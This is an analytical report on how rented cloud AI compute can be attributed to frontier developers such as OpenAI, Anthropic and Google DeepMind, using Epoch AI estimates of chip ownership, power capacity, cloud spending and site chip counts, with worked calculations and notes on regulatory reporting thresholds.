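# Attributing rented cloud compute to the AI developers who use it

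## Owners, operators and users of AI chips

Compute attribution means establishing which AI developer uses a given amount of computing capacity, whoever owns the chips. "Compute" is shorthand for both the capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation they perform. An AI developer is the company that builds a model and decides what to use its compute for. A frontier developer is one of the few that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

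Attributing compute to AI developers takes work because two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them. Its list of owners would put Oracle, whose chips mostly serve cloud customers, far above OpenAI if it were used as a ranking of AI developers.

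### From chip seller to end user

Companies such as Nvidia sell AI chips, and the chip owner is whoever holds title to them after the sale. The chips sit in a data centre, which an operator keeps powered and cooled. A cloud provider rents computing capacity to others, whether or not it owns the chips. The largest data-centre companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and all of them except Meta run a cloud business. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some capacity also passes through an intermediary, which rents it from one party and supplies it to another. Microsoft does this when it rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. The AI developer uses the capacity, and people and firms use the developer's model.

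*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of where cloud chips are located, reduces the chain to four steps: companies design the chips, fabricate them, deploy them and consume the compute. The deployment step includes the owner, building operator, cloud provider and intermediary, and most of the difficulty of attribution arises there.

One company can fill several roles. Google designs and owns chips, runs a cloud and includes the AI developer Google DeepMind. Google's total chip ownership does not show how much compute DeepMind has, because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers.

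### One campus in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's flagship data-centre site shows how many companies can stand between a chip and its user. The builder, Crusoe, once specialised in cryptocurrency mining. Crusoe (2025) announced that it would fund the site's eight buildings, with a planned 1.2 gigawatts of power, through a joint venture with funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, stated in its press release *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) that JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan. The firm described the party renting the site as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant".

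That tenant is Oracle. It is leasing the site for 15 years and supplying the hardware, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler, relaying a press report, wrote that Oracle is paying for the Nvidia chips and sub-leasing them to OpenAI. The claim that Oracle owns the chips therefore rests on press reports. The contracts could set out a different arrangement, since companies sometimes place such hardware in a joint venture or pledge it as security for a loan.

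Accounts differ on who operates the Abilene campus. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Crusoe would build and operate it, while Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) has Oracle operating the facilities as part of its cloud. Both can be right, since one company can run the buildings while another runs the machines inside them. By March 2026, two of the eight buildings were in use for both training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026).

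A register of chip sales would probably lead an investigator to Oracle, and a property search would lead to Crusoe and its investors. To identify OpenAI as the user, the investigator would need Oracle's customer accounts or a public statement. The address is also a poor guide, because in March 2026 Crusoe agreed to build two more buildings next door for Microsoft, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Attributing all ten buildings and their 2.1 gigawatts to OpenAI would overstate its capacity there by three quarters.

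### Renting machines and buying answers

Infrastructure as a service is one of two very different products that cloud companies sell as AI services. A developer rents access to chips and decides what to run on them. The provider knows which hardware the customer has and for how many hours, because it bills for them, but it normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

A firm that buys access to a hosted model gets no control over chips. It sends requests to the model, receives the output and usually pays by the amount of text. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, counts only the rental of flexible hardware as providing compute. The large clouds sell both hardware rental and access to hosted models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A "customer of Microsoft's AI cloud" may therefore be a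 developer that controls thousands of chips or a bank that runs a chatbot on a hosted model.

### What the chips do, and how to measure it

AI developers use chips for three main kinds of work. A training run is the computation that produces one model. Experiments are the many smaller computations in which researchers try out designs, data and methods. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.

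How a developer divides its compute matters because the total can be far larger than the compute used to train any one model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work. That figure covers a whole cloud, including ordinary applications, and a frontier developer's split is different. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute that year.

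Four units are common in this field. The basic one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The right-hand column applies each unit to the same cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100, released in 2023, has become the standard chip for comparisons.

| Unit | What it measures | 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second | Peak speed of a chip or cluster | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |
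| H100-equivalent (H100e) | Capacity of any mix of chips, expressed as a number of H100s | 50,000 |
| IT power | Electricity that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overheads | about 64 megawatts |
| FLOP | Amount of calculation over a period | 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, at 40% utilisation |

Epoch calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) from the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit makes it possible to add up different kinds of chips, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that computation is not a uniform commodity, and that hardware very good at one task may do much worse at another.

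An H100 has a rated draw of 700 watts, so 50,000 of them account for 35 megawatts. The servers that hold them also contain processors, fans and other parts. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, uses a multiplier of 1.82 to include these, which gives the 64 megawatts of IT power in the table. Cooling and other losses add about 8% in an efficient modern facility, for a total near 69 megawatts. An analyst who mistook the site's total power for the chips' rated power would therefore count about twice as many chips as the building holds.

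Power figures are also useful for checking other claims. Crusoe announced in 2025 that each Abilene building would have up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so this literally means 3.6 million chips per building. Even at the H100's 700 watts each, those chips would draw 2.5 gigawatts, more than twice the power planned for all eight buildings together. The Decoder's figure of 50,000 chips per building is much more plausible.

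To get from a cluster to an amount of calculation, analysts use one formula:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so the cluster's 50,000 chips peak at 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster runs at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and performs about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

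That is a very large training run. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took around 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Moving utilisation across Epoch's range changes the answer from 1.2 to 1.9 × 10²⁶. The H100 is also about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so using the 8-bit speed by mistake roughly doubles the result. Published figures do not always agree with the formula. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the 16-bit speed above, that cluster would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and some 38,000 chips would be enough. An example in the European Commission's guidelines on its AI law fits the formula better. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI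 model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example converts 370,000 H100-hours to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies utilisation of just under 50%.

A larger uncertainty is how the customer uses the chips. The formula gives what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the total compute available to a customer who has a cluster for a certain time. The customer might use all of it for one training run, split it among dozens of experiments or serve a chatbot with it, so the budget is only an upper limit for any single piece of work. If half of the 50,000 chips had been running experiments, the largest possible training run on the rest would fall to about 0.8 × 10²⁶.

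### What a government may want to know

Officials may look into rented compute to find out who has large computing capacity, who is training a particular model, or who is legally responsible for that model. They look at compute because the other ingredients of AI are harder to observe. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects that one can count and rate for speed, and a chip in use by one customer is not available to another. Very few companies make advanced chips, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town.

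All this makes compute observable in principle, but outsiders can observe much less of it in practice. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none would or could say how many chips were in any cloud region. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that some capable models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations, and monitoring aimed at frontier-scale clusters would miss a project of that size.

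Each of the three questions also requires different records. Large capacity shows up in chip sales, leases and the power supply of buildings. To learn who is training a particular model, an official needs a usage record linking specific chips on specific dates to one job and one customer, and only the cloud provider and the developer hold such records. To determine legal responsibility, an official needs to check the statute that assigns it, then contracts and company registers. In the European Union, a model's provider must notify the authorities of a very large model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and may work out its training compute from hardware use. This duty does not depend on who owns the hardware.

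The United States once had separate rules along similar lines. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. Cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The 50,000-chip cluster, with its peak of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would have fallen below the cluster threshold, but a developer that trained a single model on it for 90 days would have had to report the run.

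## How far chip ownership differs from chip use

At the end of 2025 Google owned AI chips equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, more than any other company, and OpenAI owned very few. Yet OpenAI probably had about as much compute to work with as Google DeepMind.

The comparison relies on two sets of estimates that Epoch AI published in 2026. AI Chip Owners, published in April, assigns the world's AI chips to the companies that hold them. AI Chip Users, published in September, covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute, all of them American. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX bought it).

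The table compares the two datasets for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. Epoch estimates a 90% chance that each range contains the true value.

| Developer | Chips that the developer or its parent owned | Compute that the developer used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very few | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98, all of Google (4.25–5.85) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | very few | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
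| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31, all of Meta (1.87–2.84) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55, at its Colossus sites | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The figures for use come from Epoch AI's post launching the September dataset. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives fleet figures for Google and Meta, and a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI of 635,000 H100e, with an upper end of 787,000.

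The two columns measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. Epoch generally counts a chip as owned once its seller books the revenue, when the chip may still be in transit or waiting for assembly into a server. It counts compute as used only when the chips are running in a data centre. Epoch estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e and 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million were running at the end of 2025. Used compute includes all the capacity available to a developer, even chips that sit idle for part of the day.

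### Errors from reading ownership as use

Developers that rent their chips barely appear in a list of chip owners. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, more than Meta's whole fleet, and nearly all of it is listed under other companies' names. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supplied most of OpenAI's compute, and Amazon and Google supplied most of Anthropic's. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips at the end of 2025. Many press reports say Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute may have been at one site that an ownership list assigns to Amazon.

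The phrase "owns very few" may need revising. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data credits every TPU, Google's in-house AI chip, to Google. Epoch plans to revisit this rule because Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, intends to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic also has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Leasing particular machines for five years puts a company somewhere between an owner and an ordinary cloud customer.

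The same error can distort comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) charts each country's share of the computing power of large AI systems, but notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely through cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. That share does not include chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. The September dataset cannot yet correct for this because it does not cover any Chinese developers.

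For laboratories inside large companies, ownership errs in the opposite direction and makes them look too big. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half serves outside customers, but it also runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for business users, so Epoch assigns about 35% of it to DeepMind. The other half runs DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini alongside advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving cars. Epoch assigns about 57% of this internal half to DeepMind. Averaging the two halves gives DeepMind 46% of the chips that were running:

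**4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e**

Treating Google's total compute as DeepMind's would overstate the laboratory's compute about threefold. The 46% figure is uncertain, since Epoch says the split inside each half involves a good deal of guesswork and gives a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The boundary between DeepMind's compute and the rest of Google's is also unclear, because some of DeepMind's research may serve Google's ordinary products.

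Outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta uses AI chips mainly for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems now include large models trained on thousands of chips, and they support more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue. Epoch's central estimate is that the laboratory used 52% of Meta's running chips, with a range from 33% to 81%. The laboratory's total also includes a small amount of compute, about 90,000 H100e, that Meta may have been renting by then. Meta signed large cloud deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius in 2025, and as they take effect, the chips it owns will become a less accurate measure of the chips it uses.

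Counting chips by ownership can also credit a developer with chips it has rented out. Until 2026, SpaceXAI was the only one of the five developers whose owned and used compute nearly matched. Then SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, and by mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Colossus sites but only about 1.1 million for its own laboratory. Crediting SpaceXAI with all 1.4 million and adding a usage estimate for Anthropic would count Colossus 1 twice. Epoch avoids this by leaving out compute that a parent company rents to others, including the chips Anthropic rents from Google.

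### How much of the world's compute the hyperscalers own

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter. An earlier Epoch AI text put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%.

The change probably comes from a data correction. Epoch AI published its "over two-thirds" finding on 14 April 2026, and its *Changelog* (2026) records a fix the next day. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category called "Other", which made the world total about 1 million H100e, or 5%, too large. If the total shrinks by 5% while the hyperscalers' holdings stay the same, a share of 67% becomes about 70.5%, and a share of 60% becomes about 63%, assuming the error was proportionally as large in early 2024. Both results are close to the newer figures. However,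 Epoch's launch post, dated 6 April, already has "over 70%", perhaps because Epoch updated it later.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch's chart of this share still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025.

Hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute, but their own projects do not necessarily use that much. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that it is quite unclear whether cloud customers, in-house AI laboratories or products such as search and advertising use the most.

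The remaining 29% is more scattered. Neoclouds are probably the most important group, and the largest of them, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation. The 29% also includes Chinese companies, SpaceX, research institutions, firms that buy chips for their own use, and many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing investments that governments outside the United States support. Sovereign AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of them. A regulator with the customer records of four hyperscalers (Meta has no cloud customers) would cover much of the rented compute, but a developer that wanted to avoid them could choose from dozens of smaller clouds.

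### The frontier developers' share

Epoch AI's newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch calls the article's figures more tentative than its usual data. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

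OpenAI alone accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the world's compute. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share to between 20% and 30%. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's compute, and if their laboratories use around half of what they own, that adds another 15% or so.

In the more detailed September figures, the five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million. They would be 51% of 12 million, but the slower installation that figure assumes would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. With the low end of Epoch's range for both companies (55% of Google's chips running and 62% of Meta's), the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The claim therefore still holds under the slower assumption, but only narrowly. It would fail if all five developers were at the top of their intervals, where they would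 reach 55% of the 16 million, but that would require five separate errors in the same direction.

Epoch does not fully break down the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and developers of AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI laboratories, and Epoch does not know how much compute those laboratories use. This makes it harder to find frontier developers by looking for large numbers of chips, because more than half of the chips an investigator finds will probably be used for something else.

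The proportion is shifting, however. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip production and financing may not keep up.

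### Which rankings the estimates support

On ownership, the order of Google and Meta is safe. The lowest plausible figure for Google, 4.25 million H100e, is far above the highest for Meta, 2.84 million. Rankings by use are much less certain. A rough calculation shows how much less, if one treats each developer's estimate as an independent bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to Epoch's median and interval. The results, to the nearest 5%, are:

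| Claim about the end of 2025 | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind | 60% |
| Google DeepMind had more than Anthropic | 80% |
| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | 90% |
| Anthropic had more than Meta Superintelligence Labs | 70% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs had more than SpaceXAI | 95% |

It is unclear from this evidence whether OpenAI or DeepMind was first. DeepMind's interval is so wide that it could have been anywhere from first to fourth. The order of Anthropic and Meta Superintelligence Labs is also unclear. SpaceXAI was very probably fifth, since even its wider interval in Epoch's documentation is entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

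Epoch considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, a stronger conclusion than this calculation supports. The two companies' intervals overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million, but Epoch converts both companies' electricity capacity into chips with much of the same data on Nvidia hardware. A mistake in that data would move both estimates together and leave the gap between them largely intact. Other evidence also supports Epoch's conclusion. OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025, and press reports put its bill for cloud compute at $16.3 billion, against Anthropic's $6.8 billion.

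Which developer ranks first also depends on what counts as its compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch's figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses for this. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to around 2.2 million H100e, well above DeepMind's median. The argument against including them is that OpenAI cannot switch them to research. Epoch's figure for Anthropic does include the equivalent chips, because Anthropic pays for them, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

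DeepMind's position is also uncertain because it depends on comparing different kinds of chips. Three-quarters of Google's fleet consists of TPUs, while OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips, and the H100e unit converts between them using only peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI describes such conversions as approximate and most accurate for training, where raw speed usually limits performance. Memory can matter more for inference.

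All of these rankings describe December 2025, and they go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a data analysis for Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than half the capacity of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

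Anthropic may already have closed much of its compute gap with OpenAI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would end 2026 with about 4.8 million H100e and OpenAI with about 5.2 million, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

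## Estimating a developer's rented compute from public evidence

Developers rarely publish a list of the chips they use, so outsiders have to estimate their compute from other observable evidence. This is usually power capacity and spending, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). For some developers, Epoch also counts the chips at a known data centre, or estimates the laboratory's share of its parent company's fleet.

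### From electricity to chips

In 2025 OpenAI published the total power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate computing capacity from these figures, an analyst needs to know how much a megawatt supports, which depends on the chip model.

An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts, so a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore supply 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s.

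OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling, with a short delay for installation. The assumption is reasonable because OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia hardware and reportedly rents it on long contracts, so older chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch then divides the added power among chip models in proportion to the total power that the chips sold of each model would draw. For example, if Nvidia sold one million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and one million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. A developer that added 100 megawatts that year would have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

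For the end of 2025, the calculation comes to:

**1,950 MW × about 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e**

Epoch raised OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts to 1,950 to allow for possible inaccuracy. The 890 H100e per megawatt is an average over old and new chips, and it changes quickly. A year earlier it was about 640, so 600 megawatts corresponded to 384,000 H100e. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 4.5 times.

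Rounding matters little for the latest figure but a lot for the earliest, since 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Epoch measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to try to get more precise figures, but the bars matched the rounded labels.

The estimate depends more on what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. If the figures cover whole facilities, including cooling, the chips had less power than the calculation assumes. Epoch gives this reading a 10% probability. Technology companies more often quote IT power, and the whole-facility reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch finds surprisingly low. A surprising result is a weak reason on its own to reject a reading, but OpenAI's cloud bill also suggests a larger fleet. The assumed chip mix could instead make Epoch's estimate too low, if OpenAI received Blackwell chips sooner than Nvidia's average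 customer.

For Anthropic the method needs more steps, because the company uses three families of chips and Epoch has no power figure from Anthropic itself. The starting point is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1,377 megawatts, and assumes that Trainium2, an Amazon chip, used 52% of it. Trainium2 supplies about 754 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs are close enough in efficiency for Epoch to treat them as one group, at about 977. With a 1% adjustment for Trainium2's uncertain efficiency, the blend is:

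**0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per MW**

**1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e**

The estimate is not very sensitive to the share of Trainium2. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.30 million to 1.11 million. Varying the power figure across its range gives estimates from about 0.86 million to 1.63 million, so the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on the memo.

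Amazon's disclosures help check estimates of how much of Anthropic's compute comes from Trainium2 chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of the chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts came from Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of all deployed Trainium2 capacity. Epoch considers that plausible because Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's chips.

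### From cloud bills to chips

A developer's cloud bill can also be converted into chips, given a price:

**H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Epoch uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when nobody had published a power figure for the company. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Neither total can go straight into the formula, because the fleet was growing all the time and the question is how large it was on 31 December 2024. Epoch draws a growth curve through the two totals and reads off the rate of spending at the turn of the year. A smooth curve gives about $4 billion a year. Epoch thinks that spending probably grew faster later in 2025, which lowers the rate at the start of the year to $3.58 billion:

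**$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e**

Dividing the whole 2024 bill by the same price would have given 146,000, about 30% less.

The $1.95 price is also an estimate. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it had multi-year discounts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, but its bill may include other charges that raise the effective price. Varying only the price across Epoch's range of $1.50 to $2.50 gives results from 272,000 down to 163,000 H100e.

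Prices have since become harder to guess. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e and cost about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch assumed a price of $1.34 per H100e-hour for the cloud capacity Meta rented in late 2025. An analyst who knew only Google's payments and assumed the same price would estimate about 940,000 H100e, more than three times the 280,000 estimated from the chip count.

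The same problem now affects Anthropic. The company buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $5 billion of such purchases in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half of the company's compute and infrastructure spending that quarter. The projection that Anthropic would end the year with about 4.8 million H100e is probably too high, because it assumed that the company's compute would grow as fast as its spending.

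### Counting chips at a known site

If a developer is known to be the only user of a data centre, an analyst can count the chips there instead of working from power bills or prices. The best example is Amazon's Indiana campus, part of Project Rainier. Epoch converts the campus's roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips to 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Each Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e.

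"Project Rainier" is a broader label than "the Indiana campus". In late 2025 Amazon described the project as nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in several American data centres, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, and expected Anthropic to scale to more than a million. Epoch's figure of 700,000 in Indiana alone is for the end of the year, so the two figures can be consistent if Amazon kept installing chips quickly.

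It is easier to establish who uses the site than how many chips it holds. AWSInsider's *AWS Says Project Rainier Ushers New Era of AI Training Superclusters* (2025) reports that Anthropic was training future Claude models on Rainier by October 2025. This does not rule out other users, and Epoch describes Anthropic as the site's "sole or predominant user". Amazon also has a data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst attributes to Anthropic. Epoch considers this likely, though less certain than Anthropic's use of Rainier, and concludes that the two campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

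Counting sites normally gives a minimum for a developer's compute. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a count of Amazon's Trainium campuses is consistent with a total above 1 million but is not enough to determine how far above. The minimum would be even less informative for OpenAI, because its compute was less concentrated in 2025 and its only operating campus in the Stargate building programme, at Abilene in Texas, was less powerful than Amazon's campus in Indiana.

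Sites work best for SpaceXAI, because SpaceX owned the buildings and published many of the chip counts. At the end of 2025 its two Colossus data centres near Memphis held at least 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 140,000 Blackwells:

**200,000 × 1.00 + 140,000 × 2.53 ≈ 554,000 H100e**

The main uncertainty was whether another 110,000 Blackwells had started running by 31 December. SpaceX had not published a date, but Epoch's model of the site, which uses satellite images, indicated that they were still missing in January 2026. Epoch adds 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for capacity at other sites and in other companies' clouds. For example, Oracle supplied 20,000 H100s to train the laboratory's Grok 2 in 2024.

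Even good site evidence expires. Since SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, the same chips have had a different user.

### Dividing a parent company's fleet

Outsiders cannot see a cloud bill for Google DeepMind. The estimate that it uses 1.58 million H100e assumes a 46% share of the 3.42 million that Google had running, and that share is largely judgement. The best-supported input is the finance chief's remark that half of the company's compute goes to Google Cloud, but it is unclear whether she meant half of the electricity, the money or the computing capacity.

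Epoch then estimates how much of the cloud half runs Gemini for businesses by comparing Google with Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Anthropic ahead of Google in sales of AI to businesses, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. Gemini's business customers are therefore unlikely to have needed more than that. The argument is sensible, but a mistake about Anthropic's compute would also affect the estimate for DeepMind, and Anthropic's figure already depends on OpenAI's memo.

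For the other half, Epoch looks at an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which Google's parent company says consists primarily of shared AI research and development. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion of research and development expenses at OpenAI. If half of it paid for compute at a little under $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research alone. That hourly cost is plausible for a company that designs its own chips and pays no cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch thinks this estimate may be too high and does not use it in the model.

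SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half went to Google Cloud and 40% to DeepMind's training, only 10% would remain for the consumer versions of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else Google runs on AI chips.

Meta's public statements help even less. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not to generative AI. The laboratory could still receive more than half of the AI spending, because capital spending also pays for things other than AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all counted as core business, only 21% of the total would have gone to AI for the core business. The laboratory could then have received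 the other 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending. Epoch bases its central estimate on analysts who put the split near half and half, and calls the result "pretty rough". It calls its estimate of DeepMind's share in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### Where two methods overlap

OpenAI is the only developer for which Epoch has run the power and spending methods side by side for two dates.

| OpenAI's compute | Power method | Spending method |
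|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

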